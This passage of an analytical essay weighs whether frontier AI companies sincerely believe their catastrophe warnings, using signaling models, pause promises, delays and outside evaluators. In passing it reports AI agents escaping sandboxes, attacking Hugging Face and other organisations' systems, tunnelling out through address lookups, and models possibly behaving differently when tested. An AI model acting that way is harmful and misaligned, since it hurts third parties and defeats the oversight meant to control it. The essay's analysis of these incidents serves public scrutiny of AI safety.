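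AI companies have options between closing and scaling at full speed. Anthropic, for example, could keep selling its existing models while moving researchers and computing power from capabilities work to safety work. Anyone who uses the race between companies to defend everything a company does has to explain why these options would be useless too.

### Sincere but convenient beliefs

People can sincerely believe something because it suits them. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Someone in his position has strong reasons to find the case for continuing persuasive.

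This suspicion applies more to some of the company leaders' beliefs than to others. Someone who makes a living from AI would find it most comfortable to think that AI is safe. Believing in a 10% or 20% risk of catastrophe is much less comfortable, so self-interest does not easily explain it, apart from the publicity. The belief that the world is safer if one's own company leads is very comfortable, because it allows a person to take the danger seriously, keep a well-paid job and feel that keeping it is responsible.

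A company can end up full of people who think this way without anyone deceiving themselves. Researchers who believe that building frontier AI is wrong tend not to join, and some who change their minds leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Those who remain are disproportionately people who found the case for staying convincing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the case is sound, even if they are all honest.

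Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a plausible reason for a worried person to keep building, but someone who would always put off stopping could say the same thing, so it is hard to tell whether the reason is good or just convenient.

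By September 2026 he no longer had that reason, because he had come to think that current models are ideal for studying what can go wrong and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A company that shares this view can still argue that it cannot safely slow down alone, but not that the extra time would be wasted. Releasing Fable 5.2 is therefore slightly better evidence against Anthropic's sincerity than its releases before September.

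### How far scaling should change our minds

Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. An insincere company would certainly keep scaling. How much the observer learns from seeing the company keep scaling depends on how often a sincere one would do the same.

| Chance that a sincere company would keep scaling | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is sincere, after it scales |
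|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

The original argument assumes the last row, in which no believer would continue. Someone who thinks the race is a good excuse for continuing will prefer the 90% row, where continued scaling provides almost no evidence against the company. Someone who thinks most believers would have quit, or at least slowed down sharply, might choose the 40% row, where the evidence is substantial but not conclusive.

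The models and the experiment make the 90% row easier to defend for a company that is struggling to keep up. For a leading company that says extra time would now be very valuable, a figure closer to 40% seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it.

Each new model adds little evidence that a company is insincere, because its decisions to go ahead are not independent. A company that accepts the race argument once will probably accept it the next time, so a fifth release adds little unless something important has changed since the fourth. If the decisions were independent and a sincere company had a 90% chance of going ahead with each of five models, releasing all five would lower the observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 37%. The drop is smaller when the decisions are linked.

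Stopping would be far stronger evidence of what a company believes than continuing is. Assuming that only a sincere company would give up a leading position and a profitable business, an observer who saw one do so could be nearly certain that it believed its warnings. No frontier company has stopped, which is disappointing, but that doesn't prove that the companies disbelieve their warnings.

### Conduct that the race does not excuse

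A company that says it is trapped in a race can reasonably claim that it must keep scaling to keep up. That doesn't explain everything else it does, so its other conduct can be better evidence of whether it believes its warnings than scaling is.

OpenAI's resistance to the Massachusetts evaluations is harder to reconcile with Pachocki's warning than its release of GPT-6 Astra is, because rules that bind every competitor would also hold back OpenAI's rivals.

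If a company is comfortably ahead of its rivals and keeps accelerating, fear of falling behind no longer explains what it is doing. Some margin is prudent, though, because a company may not know exactly how close its rivals are.

The race also gives a company little reason to understate its progress. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version understated what was happening.

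The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy makes an AI-driven doubling of its pace a threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its registration statement in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

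Anthropic can fairly say that rivals might learn something from its detailed data, but they would have learned very little from the words "about two". The public statement may have been literally true, but it gave a more reassuring impression than the private one.

This is awkward for Anthropic, but also for those who think it exaggerates danger for publicity. A company that wanted to impress people with its technology by frightening them could easily have rounded 1.97 up to 2, but Anthropic left the public with the impression of a lower number.

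## Promises to stop and delays of new models

No frontier company has given up scaling, but several have promised to pause it in certain circumstances, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models. A promise can tie a company's hands, while a delay is a sunk cost because the company can't recover the sales it missed.

### The delay of the first Claude

Anthropic could have released a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but it waited until March 2023. It explained that it had not wanted to speed up the race to build more capable AI. In its 2023 report, CSET compared this delay with OpenAI's conduct around GPT-4. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it and published a system card, a document describing the model's dangers and what OpenAI had done about them. CSET counted the system card as a costly signal of care and Anthropic's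 delay as a costly signal of restraint. But it thought the launch of ChatGPT had drowned out OpenAI's signal by prompting competitors to rush out their own products.

In hindsight, the delay cost Anthropic a great deal. Far more Americans now use ChatGPT than Claude, and ChatGPT's head start must explain some of that gap. But ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic probably did not know in 2022 how much it was giving up. A delay is evidence of what a company believes only to the extent that the company expects it to be costly.

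Few outsiders knew about Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude while it lasted. A hidden sacrifice is usually useless as a signal, but this one suggests that Anthropic was sincere, because an insincere company would have had little reason to make a sacrifice that earned it no trust. Anthropic may instead have delayed because Claude was not ready or because it lacked the chips to serve millions of people, and come up with a nobler explanation afterward. Internal emails from 2022 would be better evidence of its motives than anything it has said since.

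Helen Toner, one of the CSET report's three authors, was on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman complained to her in October 2023 that the report criticized OpenAI's safety work and praised Anthropic's, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the report as an academic paper. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her removed. The board fired Altman in November, for reasons that went well beyond the report. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

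Very few people read think-tank reports on signaling, yet Altman confronted a director over this one. That suggests OpenAI highly valued being seen as careful, which is the gain called *B* in the earlier examples. When *B* is large, an insincere company will give up more to look sincere, so small sacrifices are weaker evidence of sincerity.

### The life of a promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels similar to those laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level required certain safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models whenever the required safeguards were not ready.

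The promise had exceptions from the start. Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, it added that it might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. And since the policy was Anthropic's own, its board could rewrite it.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards of the policy's next level. But Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy.

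In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on its own. The new version promised regular public reports on risk, and it said Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- If it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.
- Governments had been slow to make the rules that it had hoped its policy would encourage.
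- Tests of dangerous abilities were often too inexact to show whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements by itself.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

A sincere company could find all these reasons persuasive, and Anthropic could have learned the last two only by trying. But it knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that they might not pause. If it would pause only when they did, it should have said so plainly then, and people would have trusted it less. Instead, for more than two years it earned trust with a promise that most people took to be nearly unconditional, then withdrew the promise before it had to pause.

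### The penalty for withdrawing it

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic. They valued it at $380 billion that February and at $965 billion in the spring. Its quarrel with the Pentagon peaked in the same week and took most of the public's attention.

The law did not penalize openly withdrawing a promise either. California's SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

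The clearest penalty came from people who worry about AI safety. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit had organized the 2023 extinction statement, which Dario Amodei signed. The new statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organizers also cited the fact that Anthropic no longer promised to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI to advance faster and presumably did not object to the loss of that promise.

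*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the offering. Both could hurt recruitment for years. But the offering still raised a record sum, so the penalty was surely far smaller than the cost of a long pause.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is weak evidence about whether its leaders believe their warnings, because even a sincere company will break a promise that would hurt it more to keep than to break. It is stronger evidence that promises to pause are unreliable. The other frontier companies have now seen a competitor withdraw such a promise and thrive.

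Suppose every sincere company would make the promise, but before 2026 fear of the penalty would have stopped half of insincere companies from making it. A sincere company was then twice as likely as an insincere one to make the promise, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If that fear now stops only one insincere company in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.1. This change most hurts a sincere company that wants to make a new promise, because it must now add something it cannot take back, such as money in escrow or a contract that someone else can enforce.

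### Promises at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's competitors made similar promises with similar exceptions.

| Promise | What the company would do | How it could avoid doing so |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and help it instead | OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023, revised 2025 | Stop developing a model with "Critical" dangers until it has adequate safeguards | The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
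| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024, revised 2025 | Put development or deployment on hold if a model is about to outrun its safeguards, or take other precautions | The 2025 version says adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Seoul commitments by 16 companies, including all three, 2024 | Not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |

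Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their competitors' behavior a possible excuse for doing less themselves before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This makes Anthropic's revision look less like a betrayal than a return to the industry's usual low standard.

The OpenAI Charter shows how a dramatic promise can require almost no sacrifice. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI now has competitors whose models are about as capable as its own, and at least one of them describes safety as its purpose. OpenAI has never announced that any project qualifies for its help, and nobody outside the company can prove that it should have.

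### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. On July 20 it discovered that thousands of agents had escaped and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks in late July.

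That pause applied only to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and only for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs and tests continued.

On September 20 another agent escaped. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI again stopped training and using its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days. (KSL's report, from Reuters, puts the escape on September 2, which seems to be a typing error.)

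Neither pause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction. A company that dismissed the risk of extinction would still stop its agents from attacking other businesses, for fear of lawsuits, angry governments and more bad headlines. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Carrying on might well have hurt it more than pausing, in which case the pauses were in its interest whether or not its leaders feared extinction.

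OpenAI also slowed work on its Astra model in August, which is slightly better evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which its framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI was therefore acting on what a model might do, and keeping a promise it could have avoided by interpreting its tests more generously. But Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, and the company released GPT-6 Astra early the next month. A company may rewrite its safety rules because they no longer fit the danger, which is a good reason, or because they have started to restrict it, which is a bad one. Outsiders would have to compare the two versions of the framework to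 guess which reason mattered more to OpenAI.

The pauses weaken the common excuse that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone, even briefly. OpenAI stopped twice in three months and still released a leading model between the two pauses.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September 12 essay on pacing the frontier proposed three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law might forbid such agreements. In the third, democratic governments would seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

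Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason for a company to want coordination, but asking for it is no sacrifice, because if every competitor slows equally, Anthropic keeps its lead and saves some money on computing power.

His second essay, on November 30, described measures Anthropic had started without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November until at least January. It said it would use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other measures. The answers to the four questions differ from measure to measure.

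| Action | Net cost apart from publicity | Does it differ by type? | Can outsiders see it? | Can Anthropic reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Some later sales | Somewhat | Hardly | It can't recover the weeks, but it can try to catch up |
| Moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security | Slower research for as long as they stay | Somewhat | Partly | Easily |
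| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors | Slower research, especially as AI does more of it | Probably more than the others | Hardly | Easily |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better | Immediate sales | Only a little | Yes | Easily |

The waiting period probably distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones best, because it has so little commercial purpose. Better security protects trade secrets, and better detection of misuse protects a company from scandal, so an insincere company would want both. For a company to keep a finished model from its own researchers for two weeks makes sense mainly if it fears AI improving itself too quickly, or wants people to think it does. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer, but his company could also end it without anyone outside noticing.

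People immediately asked whether the pretraining delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. I find the reply fairly convincing, because many employees must know when the run was supposed to start, and Jacob Coxon had shown that some of them were willing to denounce the company in public. Anthropic had also been selling shares to the public for eleven days, so inventing a delay would risk a lawsuit from investors. An outright lie is therefore unlikely, but Amodei could still have described the delay in a flattering way. A schedule can slip for several reasons, and he could honestly name the most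 admirable one as the main reason.

### How much time Anthropic gave up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used an AI Futures Project model to estimate how Anthropic's actions would affect when dangerous AI arrives. The model's median estimate was that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

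A six-week delay can slow Anthropic's progress so little because its other research continues. Its researchers can spend the time improving their methods, so the training run in January will produce a better model than it would have in November.

The waiting period matters more. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait as AI research became automated, Lifland expects this to delay AI that can fully automate that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These are medians from very wide ranges of estimates. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait on every company, initially 60 to 90 days, which would delay the same two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

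If Lifland is roughly right, the pretraining delay sacrifices a modest amount of research time and slows AI down only modestly. The delay would still make sense for a company that mainly feared thieves stealing its next model, because that company would want to fix its security before the model existed and would not mind that dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. The commercial cost could also exceed three days' worth, since customers pay for finished models.

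### When investors reward a delay

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced that its next product would be late. They closed 15.86% higher at $106.45, adding $190 billion to the company's value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean news report. Product delays do not usually raise a company's share price.

The delay may not have caused much of the rise, because several other things could have moved the shares:

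- **Recovery from a low price.** EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) links to its report of a 10.98% gain on the previous Friday. Working backward, the shares had been worth about $82.80 before that, just under the offering price of $83. They were already recovering before Amodei published anything.
- **A good day for technology shares.** The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rose 7.4%, and it had announced no such delay. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its own models.
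- **News about encryption.** Over the weekend, people in the industry had been passing around rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Cybersecurity shares jumped too, with Cloudflare up 11.9%. Investors may have been buying Anthropic because its models seemed more powerful, not because it was being careful. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

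Investors may also have welcomed the caution, as the Korean report suggests. One day's trading can't tell us how much each explanation contributed.

Even a small reaction would matter, however, because the company is so valuable. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, delaying it for six weeks would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales. The company was worth about $1.23 trillion before the announcement, so a rise of only 0.13% in its value would make up for the lost sales for shareholders.

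If Anthropic expected such a rise, an insincere company would have made the same announcement. If it expected a fall of 1%, it was risking $12 billion of its shareholders' money, which an insincere company would be much less willing to do. We can't infer which it expected from how the shares moved afterward. I suspect that most executives would have been nervous about announcing a delay eleven days after going public, especially since the shares had just been trading below the offering price. That makes the announcement modest evidence of sincerity, even though it seems to have turned out well.

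This will be harder to say about the next delay, because other companies have now seen a competitor announce a delay and gain $190 billion in a day. Some will conclude that the delay caused the gain, whether or not it did.

Amodei could also have been responding to pressure. The second essay appeared twelve days after the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and the waiting period addresses the critics' main complaint, which was about self-improving AI. If their criticism prompted the new measures, the penalty for withdrawing the 2023 promise was larger than it looked, and the measures are weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed beforehand. Amodei says only that the company "recently" decided on the delay. A dated record showing that it decided before November 18 would be evidence against this explanation.

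### A race that rewards good behavior

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic can make the industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top", makes the company's sincerity harder to judge. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

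If this works, companies will behave responsibly because it helps them hire, whatever they think about extinction. That would be excellent for safety, but the practice would then have a low or negative net cost for insincere companies too, so we could no longer use it to tell which companies are sincere. The reasons recruits give may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of.

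Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Either a sincere company in a competitive market or an insincere one protecting its reputation might have that record.

### "We will slow down if they do"

Most of the companies' promises to stop are now conditional. Anthropic is in effect asking someone to slow down every frontier company, including itself, while refusing to stop alone. A sincere company could take this position for the same reasons that it might keep scaling, but the position requires much less sacrifice than an unconditional promise.

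In the earlier example, a rule that bound only one company cost it 12 in profit, while a rule that also bound its rivals cost it 5. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rivals will agree to slow down. An unconditional promise to slow down costs the company 12 if it keeps it. A promise to slow down only if the rivals do has an expected cost of 0.5 (10% of 5). An insincere company would pay that for even a little trust. It would also have almost no chance of being caught breaking its word, because there is a 90% chance that it would never have to act.

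A condition can also make a promise impossible to check. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic's leaders would know whether their belief had changed, so outsiders could not check this promise, even though it sounds like the strongest in the essay. A promise to stop if a model copied itself out of the company's computers would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

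Conditional promises can still be useful. If three companies each want to slow down but fear being the only one to do so, they could sign matching promises that take effect when the third signature arrives, so that nobody has to go first. The exact wording matters, because if each company instead promises to slow down once the others have slowed down, all three can wait forever.

The waiting period is a rough measure of how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own but thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days of everyone, so its own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one it recommends. It could offer to adopt the full 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign the same commitment, and let an outsider check that it complied.

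Altman has also called for slower development, so the chance that OpenAI would accept a precise offer is probably well above zero. Such an offer would therefore test either company's sincerity better than another essay would. An insincere company would prefer to keep its terms vague, because its rivals might accept precise ones.

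## Warnings that outsiders can check

If a roofer takes a homeowner up his ladder and shows her rotten rafters, his warning is credible even though it cost him almost nothing to give. She doesn't need to know whether he is sincere or what he earns from repairs, because he could not have shown her rot in a sound roof.

Outsiders can check some of the facts behind catastrophe warnings, such as whether a model broke into someone's computers during a test. Nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade this way.

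### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people with evidence will often reveal it even when nobody requires it. Suppose every house seller in a town has a surveyor's report that scores the roof from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common. Buyers know the reports exist, and nobody can forge one. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume a score of 50, so sellers with better roofs would show their reports to get a higher price. Buyers would then assume the remaining roofs averaged 25, so sellers above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until the only sellers left are those with a score of 0, who gain nothing by showing their reports.

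Buyers trust a roof inspection report even though the seller can show it for free, because a seller with a worse roof couldn't show the same one. But the report proves only the roof's condition, not what the seller thinks of it. Evidence that outsiders can check is therefore more useful for judging whether a warning is accurate than whether the speaker is sincere.

The meaning of a company's silence depends on what the company wants people to believe. Missing test results suggest danger if the company wants to look safe, but they suggest that it has nothing frightening to show if it wants to look dangerously powerful. A skeptic who responds to a warning by demanding proof is assuming that the company wants to alarm people and would show the proof if it had any.

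This reasoning fails when buyers can't tell whether a seller has a report. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analyzed this case in 1985. Suppose a quarter of sellers never had a survey and cannot prove it. Sellers who score below 33 can hide among them. Half of the silent sellers then have no report and roofs that average 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average 17. Buyers therefore value a silent seller's roof at about 33, and nobody gains by changing what they do. AI companies can hide bad results in the same way whenever outsiders don't know which tests they ran.

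Showing evidence can also have drawbacks. If showing a report cost a seller the equivalent of 10 points, those who scored below 20 would keep quiet. For AI companies, the most alarming evidence may be the most harmful to show, since a full record of a model helping to design a pathogen would help other people do it too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for secrecy, along with the need to protect commercial information. The danger of misuse is a good reason, but a company with no evidence could give it too.

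Companies can also mislead people with true evidence by choosing what to show. Five transcripts of a model disobeying its instructions are stronger evidence that it disobeys often if the company ran 50 tests than if it ran 5 million.

### Warning a competitor

Competitors are an important audience for warnings because a company that slows down alone may achieve little. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, studies two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

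The paper finds that the labs can get stuck in a "hysteresis trap". They fear losing their position in the race, so they demand too much evidence of danger before they act, and even a compelling warning doesn't get them to act together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of two labs would start the project at a 10% risk of disaster if it were sure the other would join in, but only at a 40% risk otherwise. If both warning systems show a 25% risk, neither lab acts, although both would prefer to act together.

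Labs can also destroy trust by sharing evidence selectively. A lab that wants its rival to take a danger seriously will be tempted to show only the most frightening results. The rival may then suspect that the lab is exaggerating to slow it down, and may stop trusting any shared evidence. A sincere lab can easily make this mistake because its worry makes it more eager to persuade.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A rival with a similar model could run the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic were in roughly this position in summer 2026, when both discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, so neither had to rely on the other's word that this could happen.

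A lab that is a year behind has no similar model to test. Competitors therefore have the most trouble checking a leading company's warnings about its newest models, which may be its most important warnings.

### Incidents and embarrassing admissions

On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published one of the more useful incident reports. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was AISI's standard practice at the time, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Because we know the total number of runs, we can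 tell that this happened about a fifth of the time.

Anthropic also investigated break-ins during its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, Anthropic realized that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluators at METR, before they had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

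People can still disagree about what such facts mean. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked back this claim, and that Dario Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. A company that used fear as advertising would probably not have told Congress that its models' break-ins were mostly due to a setup mistake.

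Anthropic made other awkward admissions in its 186-page risk report that August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in an automated filter meant to help prevent chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several more admissions, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, and that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes its bad aims harder to detect from what it writes.

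These admissions are easier to believe than boasts about a model's power, because admitting carelessness doesn't help a company sell software. They also support Hubinger's claim that Anthropic is not clearly on track to control much more capable systems. But Anthropic chose what to put in the report, so readers can't tell how many failures it left out.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

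METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes critically. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

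On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

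In this case the missing evidence was bad news. A member of the public who read only the published version would have been too reassured and could not have known by how much. METR's verdict corrects for this somewhat, but readers have to trust METR about examples they can't see.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. It had less control over METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but redacted it heavily. Access helps explain the difference, since a company will want to keep more out of print when an evaluator has seen more. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw extensive private data.

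METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that hidden evidence existed, which removes the uncertainty that lets a seller with a bad roof report pass as one who has no report. Readers still could not tell how alarming the hidden evidence was. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

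### Who picks and pays the evaluators

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. They would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Whether this makes Anthropic's statements more credible depends largely on who the evaluators are and what happens if they annoy the company.

Anthropic chose its evaluators itself. On September 18, it announced the first, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it says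 that money from governments or a shared fund would be better.

Anthropic is paying for the check on its own work, and it chose a firm that does other business with it. The main problem is probably that Accenture also advises other businesses on using AI, so it has a broader interest in their thinking that AI is safe enough to buy, which might make it slow to confirm a frightening warning. The fees probably matter less. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year for a firm with annual revenue of about $70 billion.

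METR, a nonprofit, depends on AI companies in a different way. They have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use, and it needs access for much of its work. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so losing one company's goodwill would hurt METR but not ruin it.

No law stops Anthropic from replacing an evaluator it dislikes. But a publicly traded American company that dismisses its financial auditor must report the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for safety evaluators would cost companies very little and would make dismissals informative, because the public could ask what the evaluator had found.

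METR's team has made the most progress so far. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving the team employee-like access. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Accenture's work is harder to judge because many details were undecided when Anthropic announced it.

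Giving evaluators access may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, wants companies to make specific safety claims that evaluators can confirm or refute. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that companies don't usually make such claims, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. It is therefore easier for evaluators to check whether Anthropic monitored an agent than whether the agent was dangerous.

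Test results can also be unreliable because models can behave differently when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. An outsider who runs the same test would get the same misleadingly good result.

Anthropic's decision to invite evaluators in, like its support for the Massachusetts evaluations, is still some evidence of sincerity. That evidence is weaker because several competitors made a similar pledge in September, when they signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

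### What Coxon gave up

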